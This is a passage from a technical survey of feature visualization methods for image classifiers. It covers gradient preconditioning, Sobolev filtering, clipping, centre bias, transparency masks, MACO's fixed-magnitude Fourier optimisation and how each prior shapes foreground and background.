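The table shows the difference for a blur with σ = 1 pixel and a gradient that stays constant for 100 steps. The last two columns give each wave's final strength as a multiple of what one unblurred step adds. Without blur, every wave would reach 100.

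| Wavelength | Share kept by one blur | Image blurred at each step | Gradient blurred at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 98% | 44 | 98 |
| 8 pixels | 73% | 2.8 | 73 |
| 2 pixels | 1.4% | 0.015 | 1.4 |

The shortest wave settles at 0.015 when the image is blurred, but it keeps growing when the gradient is blurred and would also reach 100 after about 7,000 steps. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* counts this as an advantage, since fine detail can still appear if the gradient consistently points towards it.

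Blurring the gradient is a form of preconditioning. The blur weakens each wave that makes up the gradient but eliminates none of them, so the blurred gradient is zero only where the original is zero. The objective keeps the same maxima, but the ascent takes a different path and may end at a different maximum.

This holds only if the filter acts on the whole gradient, including the penalty's part. With the linear score w·x and a squared penalty, filtering the whole gradient leads to the image w/(2λ), the same as with no filter. Filtering only the score's gradient leads to a blurred copy of w, divided by 2λ, so the filter changes the final image and works as a prior.

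A change of coordinates can have the same effect. *Feature Visualization* stores the image as Fourier coefficients, the amplitudes and positions of its waves, and scales them so that all frequencies have equal energy. In photographs, long waves are stronger than short ones, so equal changes to the scaled coefficients alter the long waves more. If the scaling is inversely proportional to frequency, a plain gradient step changes a 32-pixel wave 256 times as much as a 2-pixel wave with the same gradient. Under Adam, which makes the steps in all coefficients about equal, the factor is closer to 16.

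Without the scaling, switching to Fourier coefficients has no effect under plain gradient ascent, because it only rotates the coordinate system. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* credits the Fourier representation itself with suppressing high-frequency noise, but its printed algorithm takes plain gradient steps on unscaled coefficients. The smoothness of its images probably comes from its random transformations, or from a scaling that the printed algorithm omits.

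Colours need separate treatment because the red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together. *Feature Visualization* measures these correlations in the training set and uses a Cholesky decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, to define new colour coordinates that are uncorrelated. If the three channels vary equally and each pair has a correlation of 0.9, a plain gradient step in the new coordinates moves a pixel 28 times as far towards lighter or darker as towards a different hue, for gradients of equal size. This reduces the garish colours that gradient ascent on raw pixel values often produces.

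It is unclear whether preconditioning also acts as a prior in practice, and *Feature Visualization* reports evidence on both sides. Ordinary gradient descent keeps improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, which suggests that preconditioning only speeds it up. But preconditioning still seems to reduce high-frequency patterns when all other regularisers are switched off.

The distinction between a preconditioner and a penalty matters less in runs of ordinary length. After 100 steps with a blurred gradient, the image contains almost no fine noise because the run stops long before the noise could build up. In a bias-free network with no penalty, the path and the stopping point determine the whole image, so the preconditioner influences it as much as a penalty would.

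### The Sobolev gradient

Baust and colleagues place several of these methods in one framework. The direction of steepest ascent depends on how one measures the size of a step. The usual measure adds up the squared changes of all the pixels, regardless of their arrangement, so a step made of fine noise counts as no larger than a smooth one. A Sobolev measure adds γ times the squared differences between the changes at neighbouring pixels, which makes a noisy step count as larger. The direction of steepest ascent under this measure is

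(I − γΔ)⁻¹ ∂s/∂x

where I leaves the gradient unchanged and Δ, the Laplacian, measures how far each value departs from those around it. Computing this direction amounts to applying a fixed smoothing filter to the ordinary gradient.

The Sobolev filter preserves more fine detail than a Gaussian. With γ = 0.5, it has the same effect on long waves as the Gaussian blur in the table, but it keeps about a third of a 2-pixel wave, whereas the Gaussian keeps 1.4%. In experiments by Baust and colleagues, it gave crisper images of the "king crab" class in VGG19, an ImageNet classifier.

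Their general update applies one filter to the gradient and another to the image:

xₜ₊₁ = Kᵢ(xₜ + ε K_g(∂s/∂x))

This is gradient filtering if Kᵢ does nothing, and image filtering if K_g does nothing. In the wider scheme, total variation and bilateral filtering are penalties, while gradient filtering changes the space being searched. Jitter falls outside the scheme because it changes the score being maximised.

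The framework does not identify a best filter, and the right amount of smoothing seems to depend on the network. Baust and colleagues reconstructed 1,000 ImageNet pictures from a layer of one network and checked whether a second network still recognised them. With reconstructions from VGG19, the second network's top choice was right for 44.0% under total variation, 43.5% under Sobolev filtering of the gradient, and only 13.8% when they filtered the image as well. With reconstructions from DenseNet121, a more recent architecture, filtering both the gradient and the image did best, with 10.4%, against 5.9% for total variation and 4.5% for filtering the gradient alone.

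### One set of values, and a test with people

Mahendran and Vedaldi wanted settings that would work across layers and architectures. Alongside the bounded-range penalty, they used β = 2 and V = B/6.5 (about 12 for their typical pixel length B of 80). They ran 300 iterations of an optimiser that, like Adam, adapts the step size for each pixel.

The jitter range depends on the layer's stride, the offset in pixels between the image regions that neighbouring units respond to. The number of possible shifts in each direction is set to about a quarter of the stride. AlexNet's class scores have a stride of 32, so the shifts range from 0 to 7 pixels. Its first layer has a stride of 4 and gets no jitter.

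Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed 25 ImageNet pictures from four AlexNet layers, using no, weak or strong regularisation. Thirteen people unfamiliar with this line of research then compared the versions of each picture. Each person's first five votes served as practice. The participants preferred some regularisation at every layer and strong regularisation in the deepest ones.

A separate measurement suggests why deep layers can tolerate stronger regularisation. Strong regularisation made reconstructions from the early layers much less accurate but had little or no effect on accuracy in the deeper ones. Deep layers discard much of a picture's fine detail, so the prior can fill it in while the reconstruction still matches the layer's activations.

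The study tested inversion, where the target is a whole layer's response to a photograph. Activation maximisation has only one number as its target, which leaves even more of the image to the prior, so it probably needs regularisation too, though the best strength may differ. The participants also judged how easily they understood an image, and a clear image can still give a wrong idea of what a unit detects.

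### Current practice

Recent work still uses the same few components, now mostly for directions in a network's activations instead of single neurons. The table lists four examples.

| Work | What it maximises | Smoothing | Random transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SALVE* (2025) | Sparse autoencoder features of a classifier | Squared magnitude penalty and total variation with β = 1 | Jitter, scaling, rotation |
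| *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) | Sparse autoencoder features of a diffusion model | Total variation and a filtered gradient | Jitter, scaling, rotation |
| *Probing the Probes* (2025) | Concept vectors | None described beyond the transformations | Rotation, scaling, cropping |
| *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) | Class scores and channels | Fourier coefficients | Jitter, scaling, rotation |

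All four use random transformations, but only two include total variation. This fits the finding in *Feature Visualization* that even small transformations are very effective, especially when combined with a general regulariser for high frequencies.

*SALVE* starts from random noise, pads the image with 16 pixels of a constant value, and shifts it by 8 pixels. For a feature associated with golf balls, circular shapes appear first, then the dimpled texture. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* applies the transformations to the diffusion model's latent, the compressed array from which the model produces an image. It uses the same regularisers for sparse autoencoder features and raw channels, so differences between the pictures should come from the choice of unit. It also counts the gradient filter as part of the penalty, although filtering the whole gradient doesn't change the objective.

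*Probing the Probes* divides its objective by the norm of the activations. In a network without biases, this stops the objective from rising with the image's contrast, which removes one reason for a magnitude penalty. Dividing by the norm does not suppress fine noise, so the transformations must do that.

### A starting recipe

For a classifier with inputs of about 224 × 224 pixels, the settings from *Feature Visualization* are a reasonable starting point:

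1. Start from faint noise, stored as scaled Fourier coefficients with decorrelated colours.
2. Use Adam with a learning rate of 0.05, for a few hundred steps in trial runs and about 2,500 for the final image.
3. Apply the six transformations listed above at every step.
4. Add a weak magnitude penalty, and leave total variation out at first.

The number of steps is a sensible first setting to adjust. Stopping a preconditioned run early is enough to make the image look smooth, so a run four times as long shows whether noise would have appeared later. If the longer run looks worse, the image needs more regularisation, and a shorter run would only hide the problem.

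Jitter is the next setting to adjust. A regular grid in the picture suggests that the shifts are too small compared with the stride of the layer that causes it. If the grid is gone but the shapes look smeared or fanned out, narrowing the range of rotation and scaling may help. The weight of the magnitude penalty is set after that, by comparing the pixel values with those of photographs.

Total variation is best left until last, because it penalises real edges along with the noise. With the normalisation that Mahendran and Vedaldi use, sensible initial values are β = 2 and a weight of 1, which should then be adjusted to the lowest value that removes the remaining grain. If the edges become too soft, it is best to reduce the weight first and then lower β to 1.5. If isolated bright pixels appear, β should be higher. Total variation also lowers the contrast, so the magnitude penalty may need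 a small correction afterwards. In a comparison of several units, all of these settings should be the same for every unit, since otherwise a difference in sharpness or texture may come from the settings.

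## What the priors do to foreground and background

A class image made with a magnitude penalty often shows parts of an object surrounded by grey. The pixels that depict the class's object are the foreground, and the rest are the background. The penalty can produce a grey background even when the network relies heavily on backgrounds, so the grey doesn't show that the network ignores them.

### What grey means

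Under the squared penalty, a pixel that does not affect the unit ends up at the mean colour of the training set, which usually looks grey.

In some cases the architecture guarantees that part of the image has no influence on the loss. When Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstruct a photograph from a network's features, they can restrict the loss to some of those features by multiplying the others by zero. Each position in AlexNet's third convolutional layer depends on a square of 99 × 99 pixels, and neighbouring squares are 16 pixels apart. A window of 5 × 5 neighbouring positions in the middle of the layer therefore depends on 99 + 4 × 16 = 163 pixels in each direction, while the image is 227 pixels wide. If the loss is restricted to this window, it has no gradient in the rest of the image, almost half the area, and the penalties alone determine what appears there.

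A magnitude penalty alone would turn that region grey, but total variation also spreads colour outwards from the border. With Mahendran and Vedaldi's standard settings (a sixth-power magnitude penalty and β = 2), a colour of typical strength at a straight border would still have about half its strength 10 pixels further out and 31% after 30 pixels, if the optimisation converges. The sixth-power penalty hardly affects faint colours, so little opposes the spread. A squared penalty on the same scale would leave only about 1% after 30 pixels. A region that cannot affect the features may therefore have a tint that comes entirely from the prior.

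A class score can usually depend on every pixel, so a grey background in a class image has other possible explanations. One is that the background evidence is spread thinly over many pixels. Suppose 1,000 object pixels have a weight of 1 each and 40,000 background pixels have 0.1 each. Under the squared penalty with λ = 0.5, each pixel's value equals its weight. The object then adds 1,000 to the score and the background adds 400, or 29% of the total. But if the display shows the object pixels 80 brightness levels away from grey, the background pixels are only 8 levels away, and a viewer may not notice them.

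The background can also disappear completely if its evidence is weak, even when there is enough of that evidence to dominate the classification of a photograph. Suppose the background's evidence counts only above a threshold of 300, as it might in a network with biases. At its best contrast, the background would add 400 − 300 = 100 to the score and 200 to the penalty, so the best image leaves it exactly grey. Yet in a photograph where every pixel had a value of 1, the background would add 3,700 to the score and the object only 1,000.

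Grey may also be the colour that gives the highest score. If a pixel contributes −10x² to the score, its best value is zero, which is grey, and changing it to 1 lowers the score by 10. The gradient at zero is still zero, as it is for a pixel with no influence, and the two look identical in the class image. This ambiguity arises because the penalty measures distance from grey. If it measured distance from black, regions without influence would turn black, and a grey region would be evidence that the network responds to grey.

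A background full of patterns is no easier to interpret, because optimisation also changes pixels far from the object in whatever way slightly raises the score.

### Setting unimportant pixels to zero

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* addresses this clutter directly. Its update rule takes a gradient step of size η and then applies a regularising operation r to the result:

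x ← r(x + η ∂s/∂x)

Because r comes last, a pixel that it sets to zero is still zero when the run ends. With the gradient added after the operation, the last step would put some colour back everywhere. The method combines four operations:

1. Decay multiplies the image by 1 − θ, which is the squared penalty in another form.
2. Gaussian blur suppresses fine patterns. Applying it only every few steps saves computation.
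3. Clipping by norm computes the length of each pixel's RGB vector and sets the pixels with the shortest vectors to zero.
4. Clipping by contribution sets a pixel to zero if it has little effect on the unit.

One could measure a pixel's contribution by setting it to zero and running the network again, but an image of 227 × 227 pixels would need 51,529 runs per step. The method uses a linear approximation instead, which needs only one backward pass. It multiplies each colour value by its gradient, adds the three products and takes the absolute value:

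|Σ_c x_c · ∂s/∂x_c|

Taking the absolute value keeps pixels that lower the score, as well as those that raise it, from being clipped. Gradient ascent already corrects the former, and clipping them would make a large change using an approximation that holds only for small changes.

Clipping by norm and clipping by contribution rank pixels in the same order when a squared penalty is the only prior. The gradient at the final image is then 2λx, so a pixel's contribution is 2λ times the squared length of its RGB vector. The rankings differ when another prior has affected the colours. Blurring, for example, can spread colour from a strong edge to a neighbouring pixel that has no effect on the unit. Clipping by norm may keep that pixel, while clipping by contribution removes it.

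The settings came from a random search over 300 combinations. The four selected combinations, shown below, produced different but recognisable pictures of the "gorilla" class.

| Decay per step | Blur width | Pixels clipped by norm | Pixels clipped by contribution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, every 4 steps | 50% | 0 | A few important regions |
| 0.3 | None | 20% | 0 | Fine patterns |
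| 0.0001 | 1.0, every 4 steps | 0 | 0 | Smooth, coarse patterns |
| 0 | 0.5, every 4 steps | 0 | 90% | A tenth of the pixels remain |

The clipping thresholds are percentiles, so the researcher decides in advance how much of the image will be grey. With 90% clipping, about 5,150 pixels remain, roughly the area of a square 72 pixels wide. The same number remain whether the network recognises the class from a small detail or from a whole scene, so the size of the grey area is not informative, though the position of the remaining pixels is.

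Clipping also tends to preserve the pixels that survive the early steps. If the gradients stay constant and there is no decay, a pixel that survives 50 steps has accumulated 50 contributions, while one clipped at every step has only the latest. The clipped pixel can return only if a single step takes it past one of the surviving pixels. Which regions remain visible may therefore depend on the first few steps, when the image contains little structure.

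The setting judged best overall, which produced most of the published pictures, used no clipping and an almost negligible decay of 0.0001. Both clipping operations made images harder to interpret when applied too strongly, so a cleaner background did not always help. People chose the settings by looking at the results, so they favoured recognisable pictures whether or not these represented the network accurately.

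### Why objects repeat and break into pieces

Class images also tend to contain too much foreground. An "ostrich" image may have several heads and no complete bird. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) points out that each gradient step both strengthens the ostriches already in the image and starts new ones elsewhere. The gradient is the sum of these changes and does not separate them.

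The magnitude penalty encourages repetition. Suppose a score adds up the evidence from all positions and is proportional to contrast. Replacing one object with four copies at half the contrast leaves the squared penalty unchanged, because 4 × (1/2)² = 1, but doubles the score, because 4 × 1/2 = 2. Under a sixth-power penalty, four copies with the same total penalty as the original would have about 3.2 times its score. Total variation with β = 1 is neutral, since four copies at a quarter of the contrast leave both the penalty and the score unchanged. Real networks add evidence less simply, but most of the usual penalties do not discourage a second object.

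The same trade-off can explain the fragments. If an ostrich's head is strong evidence for the class and its body is weak evidence, adding another head raises the score more than adding a body with the same penalty. A penalty that compares only neighbouring pixels cannot detect when a head has no body.

The choice of unit also affects how much background appears. A channel contains the same neuron at every position, so maximising the whole channel fills the canvas with copies of whatever that neuron detects. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) gives this as the reason channel visualisations have no empty areas. The repetition follows from the objective and does not show that the network is tuned to repeated objects.

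Nguyen and colleagues suspected that class images also come out fragmented because a class contains several kinds of photograph, which they call facets. The "bell pepper" class includes red and green peppers, whole and cut, alone and in groups. The objective does not specify which facet to produce, so different parts of the image may develop into fragments of different facets.

### Starting from an average photograph

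To produce one facet at a time, Nguyen and colleagues changed the starting image. Their procedure for a class has five steps:

1. Run its roughly 1,300 training images through the network and record the 4,096 activations of the second-to-last layer.
2. Reduce each list of activations to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, then to two with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a plane.
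3. Divide the points into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster.
5. Start activation maximisation from each average.

Averages of 15 images worked better than single images or averages of 50, 100 or 200. The resulting pictures had more natural colours and fewer repeated fragments. Their backgrounds also differed between classes, whereas earlier methods gave almost every class similar background colours. The "fishing reel" images included reels against ocean blue and forest green, and the "pool table" images included a table on white and tables in dark rooms.

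The starting image supplies at least part of these backgrounds. For the "milk can" class, the optimisation started from an average image containing a blurred brown surface, and turned that surface into a table with a milk can on it. The network contributed the details, since the average had none.

Nguyen and colleagues used total variation and jitter, neither of which discourages large areas of uniform colour. A blue sky in the starting image could remain just because nothing removes it. A magnitude penalty would fade the sky towards grey in a long enough run if the sky did not affect the score. Adding this penalty and seeing which colours remain would help separate the network's contribution from that of the starting image.

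The result does not always resemble the starting image. Runs that began with stuffed or cut-open peppers produced whole peppers. The "ostrich" unit also responded strongly to some photographs of other animals, and an average image dominated by wild dogs, cows and giraffes still turned into ostriches. These cases are better evidence of what the network has learned about the class than those where the result resembles the average.

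Nguyen and colleagues were unsure why the method works. The average might provide a general colour layout, or it might contain faint copies of the 15 originals, one of which the optimisation recovers. The optimisation often did not follow the strongest outlines in the average and produced the object at a different size. This favours the colour-layout explanation, but they considered it inconclusive.

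The method also shows that some classes have no clear division between foreground and background. "Grocery store" names a place, so the produce and the shop are both part of the subject. Images made for this class included rows of produce, and the network labelled two of these images most confidently as "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" second.

### Favouring the centre

Nguyen and colleagues' second remedy gives pixels near the centre more updates than those near the edges. They had noticed that heavy smoothing tends to produce a single blurred object in the middle of the canvas, so they start with such an object and sharpen it while limiting the chance for new ones to form.

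| Phase | Steps | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | Heavy smoothing, large steps, canvas 227 pixels wide |
| 2 | 150 | Less smoothing, smaller steps, canvas 272 pixels wide |
| 3 | 150 | Little smoothing, much smaller steps, canvas 327 pixels wide |
| 4 | 30 | Updates only in the centre, using the middle 127 × 127 pixels of the gradient |
| 5 | 10 | The same cropped gradient, with random shifts across the whole canvas |

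Because the network takes only 227 × 227 pixels, each step in the second and third phases uses a random crop of the larger canvas. The crop's centre must lie in a small square in the middle of the canvas, so the crop often leaves out the outer pixels. The step size falls from 11 to 6 and then to 1, which makes it harder for a new object to grow once the first has formed. The last phase evens out the sharpness between the centre and the edges.

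Images made with centre bias had far fewer duplicate objects, although the method does not guarantee a single object. It produced one milk can, for example, but no table under it. The table may be missing as much because of the schedule as because of the network, since pixels near the edge were updated less. Combining centre bias with a start from an average photograph restored the table. The combination was not noticeably better than the average start alone, perhaps because ImageNet photographs usually have one object in the middle and their averages already provide that layout.

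All these comparisons were by eye. A single object in the centre resembles the training photographs more closely than a crowd of fragments does, but the schedule imposes that arrangement, so we cannot tell from it whether the network distinguishes one ostrich from five.

### An optimised transparency channel

Colour cannot show whether a grey area is unimportant or needs to be grey. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* adds a separate value for each pixel, its opacity α, which ranges from 0 (fully transparent) to 1 (fully opaque). Before each run of the network, the method places the image over a background b:

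o = αx + (1 − α)b

The network receives only the combined image o. The gradient passes back through the formula to both the colours and the opacities, so gradient ascent can optimise them together.

The background changes randomly at every step. With a fixed black background, a transparent pixel would be black, and the unit might be responding to the black. Because the background changes, a pixel can stay transparent without weakening the unit's response only if the unit responds about equally well to whatever appears there.

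Under a colour penalty, the pixel that contributes −10x² to the score stays grey and looks the same as a pixel without influence. If it is transparent, however, random values appear in its place. When these have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, they lower the score by 10 on average. Making the pixel opaque and grey avoids this loss, so the transparency channel can show it as solid grey, while a pixel without influence becomes transparent.

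Random backgrounds alone would not produce any transparency, because a fully opaque image gives complete control over what the network receives. The method therefore makes opacity costly by maximising

s(x, α) × (1 − ᾱ)

where ᾱ is the average opacity of the image. For an image of N pixels, differentiating this product shows that making a pixel more opaque is worthwhile only if

∂s/∂αᵢ > s / (N(1 − ᾱ))

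In an image of 50,000 pixels with an average opacity of 50%, raising one pixel's opacity must increase the score by more than 1/25,000 of its current value per unit of opacity. The required rate rises as the image becomes more opaque, and at an average opacity of 90% it is five times as high.

Multiplying the score by a constant changes both sides of this condition equally, so the method, unlike the magnitude penalty, doesn't need a penalty weight that depends on the scale of the unit. The score must be positive, though, because with a negative score the product rewards opacity.

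The type of background made no meaningful difference in the published experiments, as long as it was random enough. Crops of real images and several kinds of noise gave similar results, so the final version used smooth Gaussian noise. The similar results make it less likely that the transparent areas depend on one type of noise, though the comparison was again visual.

Transparent areas may still affect the score, because the opacity penalty removes pixels whose influence is too small to outweigh it, just as the magnitude penalty fades weak evidence. The method distinguishes areas where grey raises the score from areas where colour makes little difference. It is most useful for single neurons and class scores, since every part of the canvas affects the score for a whole channel. MACO, a later method, derives transparency from gradients instead of optimising it.

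### When the network has learned the context

Sometimes the background in a class image does come from the network. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) made images of dumbbells, starting from random noise, and each image also showed a muscular arm attached. Under the definition used here, the arm is background because it is not part of the dumbbell.

The prior cannot easily explain the arms in the dumbbell images. It required the images to have statistics like those of natural images, such as correlations between neighbouring pixels. This favours smooth shapes, but it contains no information about arms or where they attach. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

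The arms show that arm-like shapes raise the dumbbell score, at least in the images that the optimisation reached, but not that the network needs an arm to recognise a dumbbell. Activation maximisation keeps adding evidence after the classification is secure, so it can include context that would rarely change the network's decision about a photograph.

In another example, Nguyen and colleagues optimised for the "fishing reel" class, starting from images that contained a fish on grass, and the optimisation added more fish instead of reels. The starting images suggested a fish, but the added fish must have raised the "fishing reel" score, or at least come with changes that did.

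One can measure how much context matters for photographs by hiding part of each one and checking whether the network still recognises it. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) did this in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* after noticing that vision transformers produced better backgrounds in feature visualisations than convolutional networks. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and can combine information from all of them in every layer.

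The two tests used ImageNet training photographs that came with bounding boxes, which are rectangles drawn around the labelled object. One test hid everything outside the box, and the other hid everything inside it. The table gives top-5 accuracy for four of the eight networks. Top-5 accuracy is the percentage of photographs for which the correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

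| Network | Type | Full photograph | Object box only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L16 | Transformer | 99.57 | 96.18 | 33.69 |
| ViT-B16 | Transformer | 99.22 | 95.64 | 31.59 |
| ResNet-152 | Convolutional | 98.85 | 90.74 | 19.68 |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 98.00 | 89.69 | 18.69 |

Across all eight networks, accuracy on the background alone was 28% to 34% for the transformers and 16% to 20% for the convolutional networks. Guessing five of 1,000 classes at random would give 0.5%, so both types extract a lot of information from backgrounds. The transformers' accuracy also fell less when the background was removed, by 3.6 percentage points for ViT-B16 compared with 8.3 for ResNet-50.

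These results are compatible. The background is mostly redundant for a transformer when the object is visible, but it is enough to identify the class in nearly a third of the photographs when the object is missing. This is another reason why context in a class image cannot show how often a network depends on that context.

The test has some weaknesses. A rectangle around a wolf also contains some of the grass and snow at its feet, as Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge, so the "object only" images still include some background. Hiding the box removes the object more completely, but the shape of the blank rectangle may reveal something about what was there. The networks had probably also trained on these photographs, so they might recognise a particular background from memory. Because the networks were pretrained, differences in their training may also explain some of the gap between the two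 types.

Individual units can also respond to backgrounds. Ghiasi and colleagues found a unit in ViT-B16 whose optimised image showed grass and snow. In the photograph that activated it most, the unit responded to the patches around a wolf but not to the wolf. Another unit's optimised image looked like gravel, and that unit responded to a pebbly road but not to the lizard on it. In both cases the optimised image matched the active patches, which makes it more likely that the unit detects the background texture and that the texture in the image is not just a product of the prior.

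The optimisation used total variation, jitter, random colour changes and added noise, but no magnitude penalty, so nothing pulled uninfluential areas back to grey. A detailed background in one of these images would therefore not by itself show that the network relies on it. The masking test and the activity on the patches are stronger evidence.

### How each prior affects the two regions

| Prior | Effect on the foreground | Effect on the background | Likely misreading |
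|---|---|---|---|
| Squared magnitude penalty | Strong evidence stands out, and objects may repeat at lower contrast | Areas without influence turn grey, and weak evidence fades | A grey background means that the network ignores backgrounds |
| Total variation | Fine detail disappears, and edges soften when β = 2 | Uniform colours remain and may spread from the object | The unit responds to every colour around the object |
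| Clipping by norm or contribution | Only the highest-ranked parts remain | A fixed share of the pixels becomes grey | The network needs nothing except the visible parts |
| Starting from an average photograph | The object resembles one kind of training example | The colours and layout of that group often remain | The network supplied the whole setting |
| Centre bias | One central object becomes more likely | The edges get fewer updates and less detail | The network expects a single object in the middle |
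| Transparency with random backgrounds | Areas that raise the score enough become opaque | Areas that can vary at little cost become transparent | Transparent areas have no influence at all |

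## Matching the statistics of natural images

A magnitude penalty and total variation describe photographs only loosely. Another option, which doesn't require training a generator, is to measure some property of real photographs and make the optimised image match it.

Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, did this with small patches in order to correct unnatural colours. They showed how little a classifier's deeper layers constrain colour. Six versions of one photograph in garish, pop-art colours changed the activations of the last pooling layer by less than 1%, so an optimisation that targets these activations can end at any of the six. Their regulariser adds a third term to the usual penalties on magnitude and on differences between neighbours:

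R(x) = a‖x‖² + b‖∇x‖² + c Σₚ ‖x̃ₚ − d̃ₚ‖²

Here x̃ₚ is a patch of the image and d̃ₚ is the most similar patch in a database of photographs. Each is normalised by the mean and standard deviation of the whole image it comes from, which makes sensible matches possible while the colours are still wrong. The algorithm alternates between finding the best matches and updating the image.

Wei and colleagues reconstructed 100 ImageNet photographs from network activations with a relative error of 0.32. Mahendran and Vedaldi's method had an error of 0.51 when it started from noise and 0.45 when it started from the database patches, so a good starting image explains only part of the gain. For class images, the patches came from validation photographs of the same class, so the colours in the resulting images can't show which colours the network has learned.

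### MACO: fixed magnitude, free phase

Fel, Boissin and colleagues introduced magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO) in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*. MACO takes one measurement from photographs and uses it for every unit. They had used the Fourier method from *Feature Visualization* to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes of a vision transformer. On average, these images had far more energy in high frequencies than photographs do. Images from older networks such as VGG did not have this excess. Fel and colleagues suggest that boosting low frequencies no longer works in very deep models. This is plausible, since the boost is a preconditioner and doesn't forbid high frequencies.

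MACO forbids the excess outright. A Fourier transform F turns an image into a list of waves, each with a magnitude r (its strength) and a phase φ (the position of its crests). The method sets every r to its average over a set of photographs such as ImageNet and optimises only the phases:

maximise over φ: E[s(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})))], with r = average of |F(x)| over photographs

F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, and τ is a random transformation. Only two transformations remain. One adds uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1, and the other takes a random crop, averaging 25% of the image, and enlarges it to the network's input size. Runs in the published experiments took 256 steps.

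The choice of phase rests on experiments showing that people can recognise a photograph rebuilt from its phases alone. In *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, Yıldırım (2026) tested whether classifiers behave similarly by combining the phases of one image with the magnitudes of another inside a hidden layer. In three networks, including the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the prediction followed the image that supplied the phases, or the signs of the activations. Removing all image-specific magnitude hardly changed accuracy. These results support the premise only indirectly, because MACO fixes the Fourier magnitudes of the pixels, while the experiments changed those of hidden activations.

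### What the constraint replaces and what it rules out

An image's squared norm depends only on its Fourier magnitudes, which MACO fixes, so every image it can produce has the same norm. For example, the pixel rows (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, −1) both have Fourier magnitudes 2, 2, 2, 2 and differ only in phase, and the squares of their pixel values both sum to 4. A penalty on the squared norm would therefore have no gradient with respect to the phases, and MACO satisfies Erhan and colleagues' norm constraint automatically.

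The squared differences between neighbours sum to 8 in both rows, if the last pixel counts as a neighbour of the first. This sum also depends only on the magnitudes, as does any penalty that weights each wave's squared magnitude according to its frequency. Total variation with β = 2 and the penalty equivalent to a Gaussian blur both have this form, so MACO, which fixes the magnitudes, needs neither penalty and has no λ to choose.

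Some penalties would still have an effect. A sixth-power penalty is 64 for the first row and 4 for the second, because aligned phases concentrate the energy in one bright pixel. MACO does not directly prevent such peaks, so it relies on the random crops and noise to do so.

The price is that many images are out of reach:

- Repetitive patterns across the whole canvas. If magnitude falls in inverse proportion to frequency, as it roughly does in photographs, stripes with a wavelength of 8 pixels can carry less than 0.01% of the energy in an image 224 pixels wide. In a picture made only of such stripes, they carry all of it. A small striped patch can still appear, because its energy is spread over many neighbouring frequencies.
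- A faint image, or one with a cheap blank background. The total energy is fixed, so if an object occupies a quarter of the canvas and the rest is grey, the object must have twice the usual contrast.
- The full contrast of a typical photograph. If a wave has a magnitude of 1 in half of the photographs and 3 in the other half, MACO gives it a magnitude of 2 and an energy of 4, while the average energy is 5.

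The constraint also doesn't discourage repetition. Like the squared penalty, it allows several fainter copies in place of one object. Because the network receives random crops, every part of the canvas has to excite the unit by itself.

### A transparency mask from the gradients

In regions that do not affect the unit, MACO leaves not grey but noise with a natural spectrum, which can look like a meaningful texture. Fel and colleagues therefore compute a mask to hide such regions. By the chain rule,

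∂s/∂φ = (∂s/∂x)(∂x/∂φ)

so every step already computes the gradient with respect to the pixels. The method stores these gradients and averages them over the run. Pixels with a large average gradient become opaque, and the others become transparent.

This mask takes almost no extra computation, whereas the optimised transparency channel in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* needs extra variables and random backgrounds. But the mask plays no part in the optimisation, so the method doesn't test whether the unit would respond equally well if the transparent areas changed. The average also includes early steps, when the image was still mostly noise. The mask therefore shows where the score was sensitive during the run, which may not be where the finished image matters most.

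### How well MACO works

Fel and colleagues made 500 class images for each of three networks (FlexiViT, ViT and ResNetV2) and tested them on six other classifiers. The classifiers recognised between 48% and 97% of the MACO images, depending on the pair of networks, and between 20% and 64% of those from the earlier Fourier method. MACO did better for all 18 pairs.

The gain in realism was smaller. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the features that a recognition network computes for two sets of images, and a lower value means the sets are more alike. The FID between MACO's images and photographs was 231 for FlexiViT and 313 for ResNetV2, compared with 250 and 318 for the Fourier method.

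An ablation on FlexiViT casts doubt on how much of this comes from the magnitude constraint.

| Method | FID | Class score |
|---|---|---|
| MACO without the mask | 208 | 5.05 |
| The same, without crops | 299 | 8.18 |
| The same, without crops or noise | 325 | 11.7 |
| Fourier method | 259 | 3.22 |
| Fourier method without transformations | 313 | 12.4 |

When neither method uses transformations, MACO has a slightly worse FID than the Fourier method. Its FID is better only when each method uses its own, different transformations. Without transformations, MACO's images were still somewhat closer to photographs of the target class, as measured by the distance to the nearest photograph in the network's intermediate layers. The constraint probably helps, but the aggressive cropping seems to account for much of the improvement in FID.

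In a test of whether the images help people predict the network's behaviour, 174 participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square hiding a different part, and chose the copy that would activate a class unit more strongly. The log-odds of a correct answer were 0.92 higher with unmasked MACO images than with no visualisations, and 0.69 higher with masked ones. Someone who would be right 60% of the time without visualisations would therefore be right about 79% and 75% of the time, respectively. The difference between the two MACO versions was not significant, so the mask had no demonstrated benefit. Results with the Fourier images did not differ significantly from those with no visualisations.

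All the units were class outputs, so participants who could tell from the images that a unit was "broccoli" knew most of what they needed to answer. The study did not test ordinary photographs, which might have helped as much. The study therefore shows that MACO images are recognisable enough to be useful, but not that they reveal anything a photograph would miss.

### VITAL: matching activations instead of pixels

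*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) moves the comparison with photographs from the image itself to the network's activations. The method searches for an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of reference photographs. It has no term that raises the unit's value.
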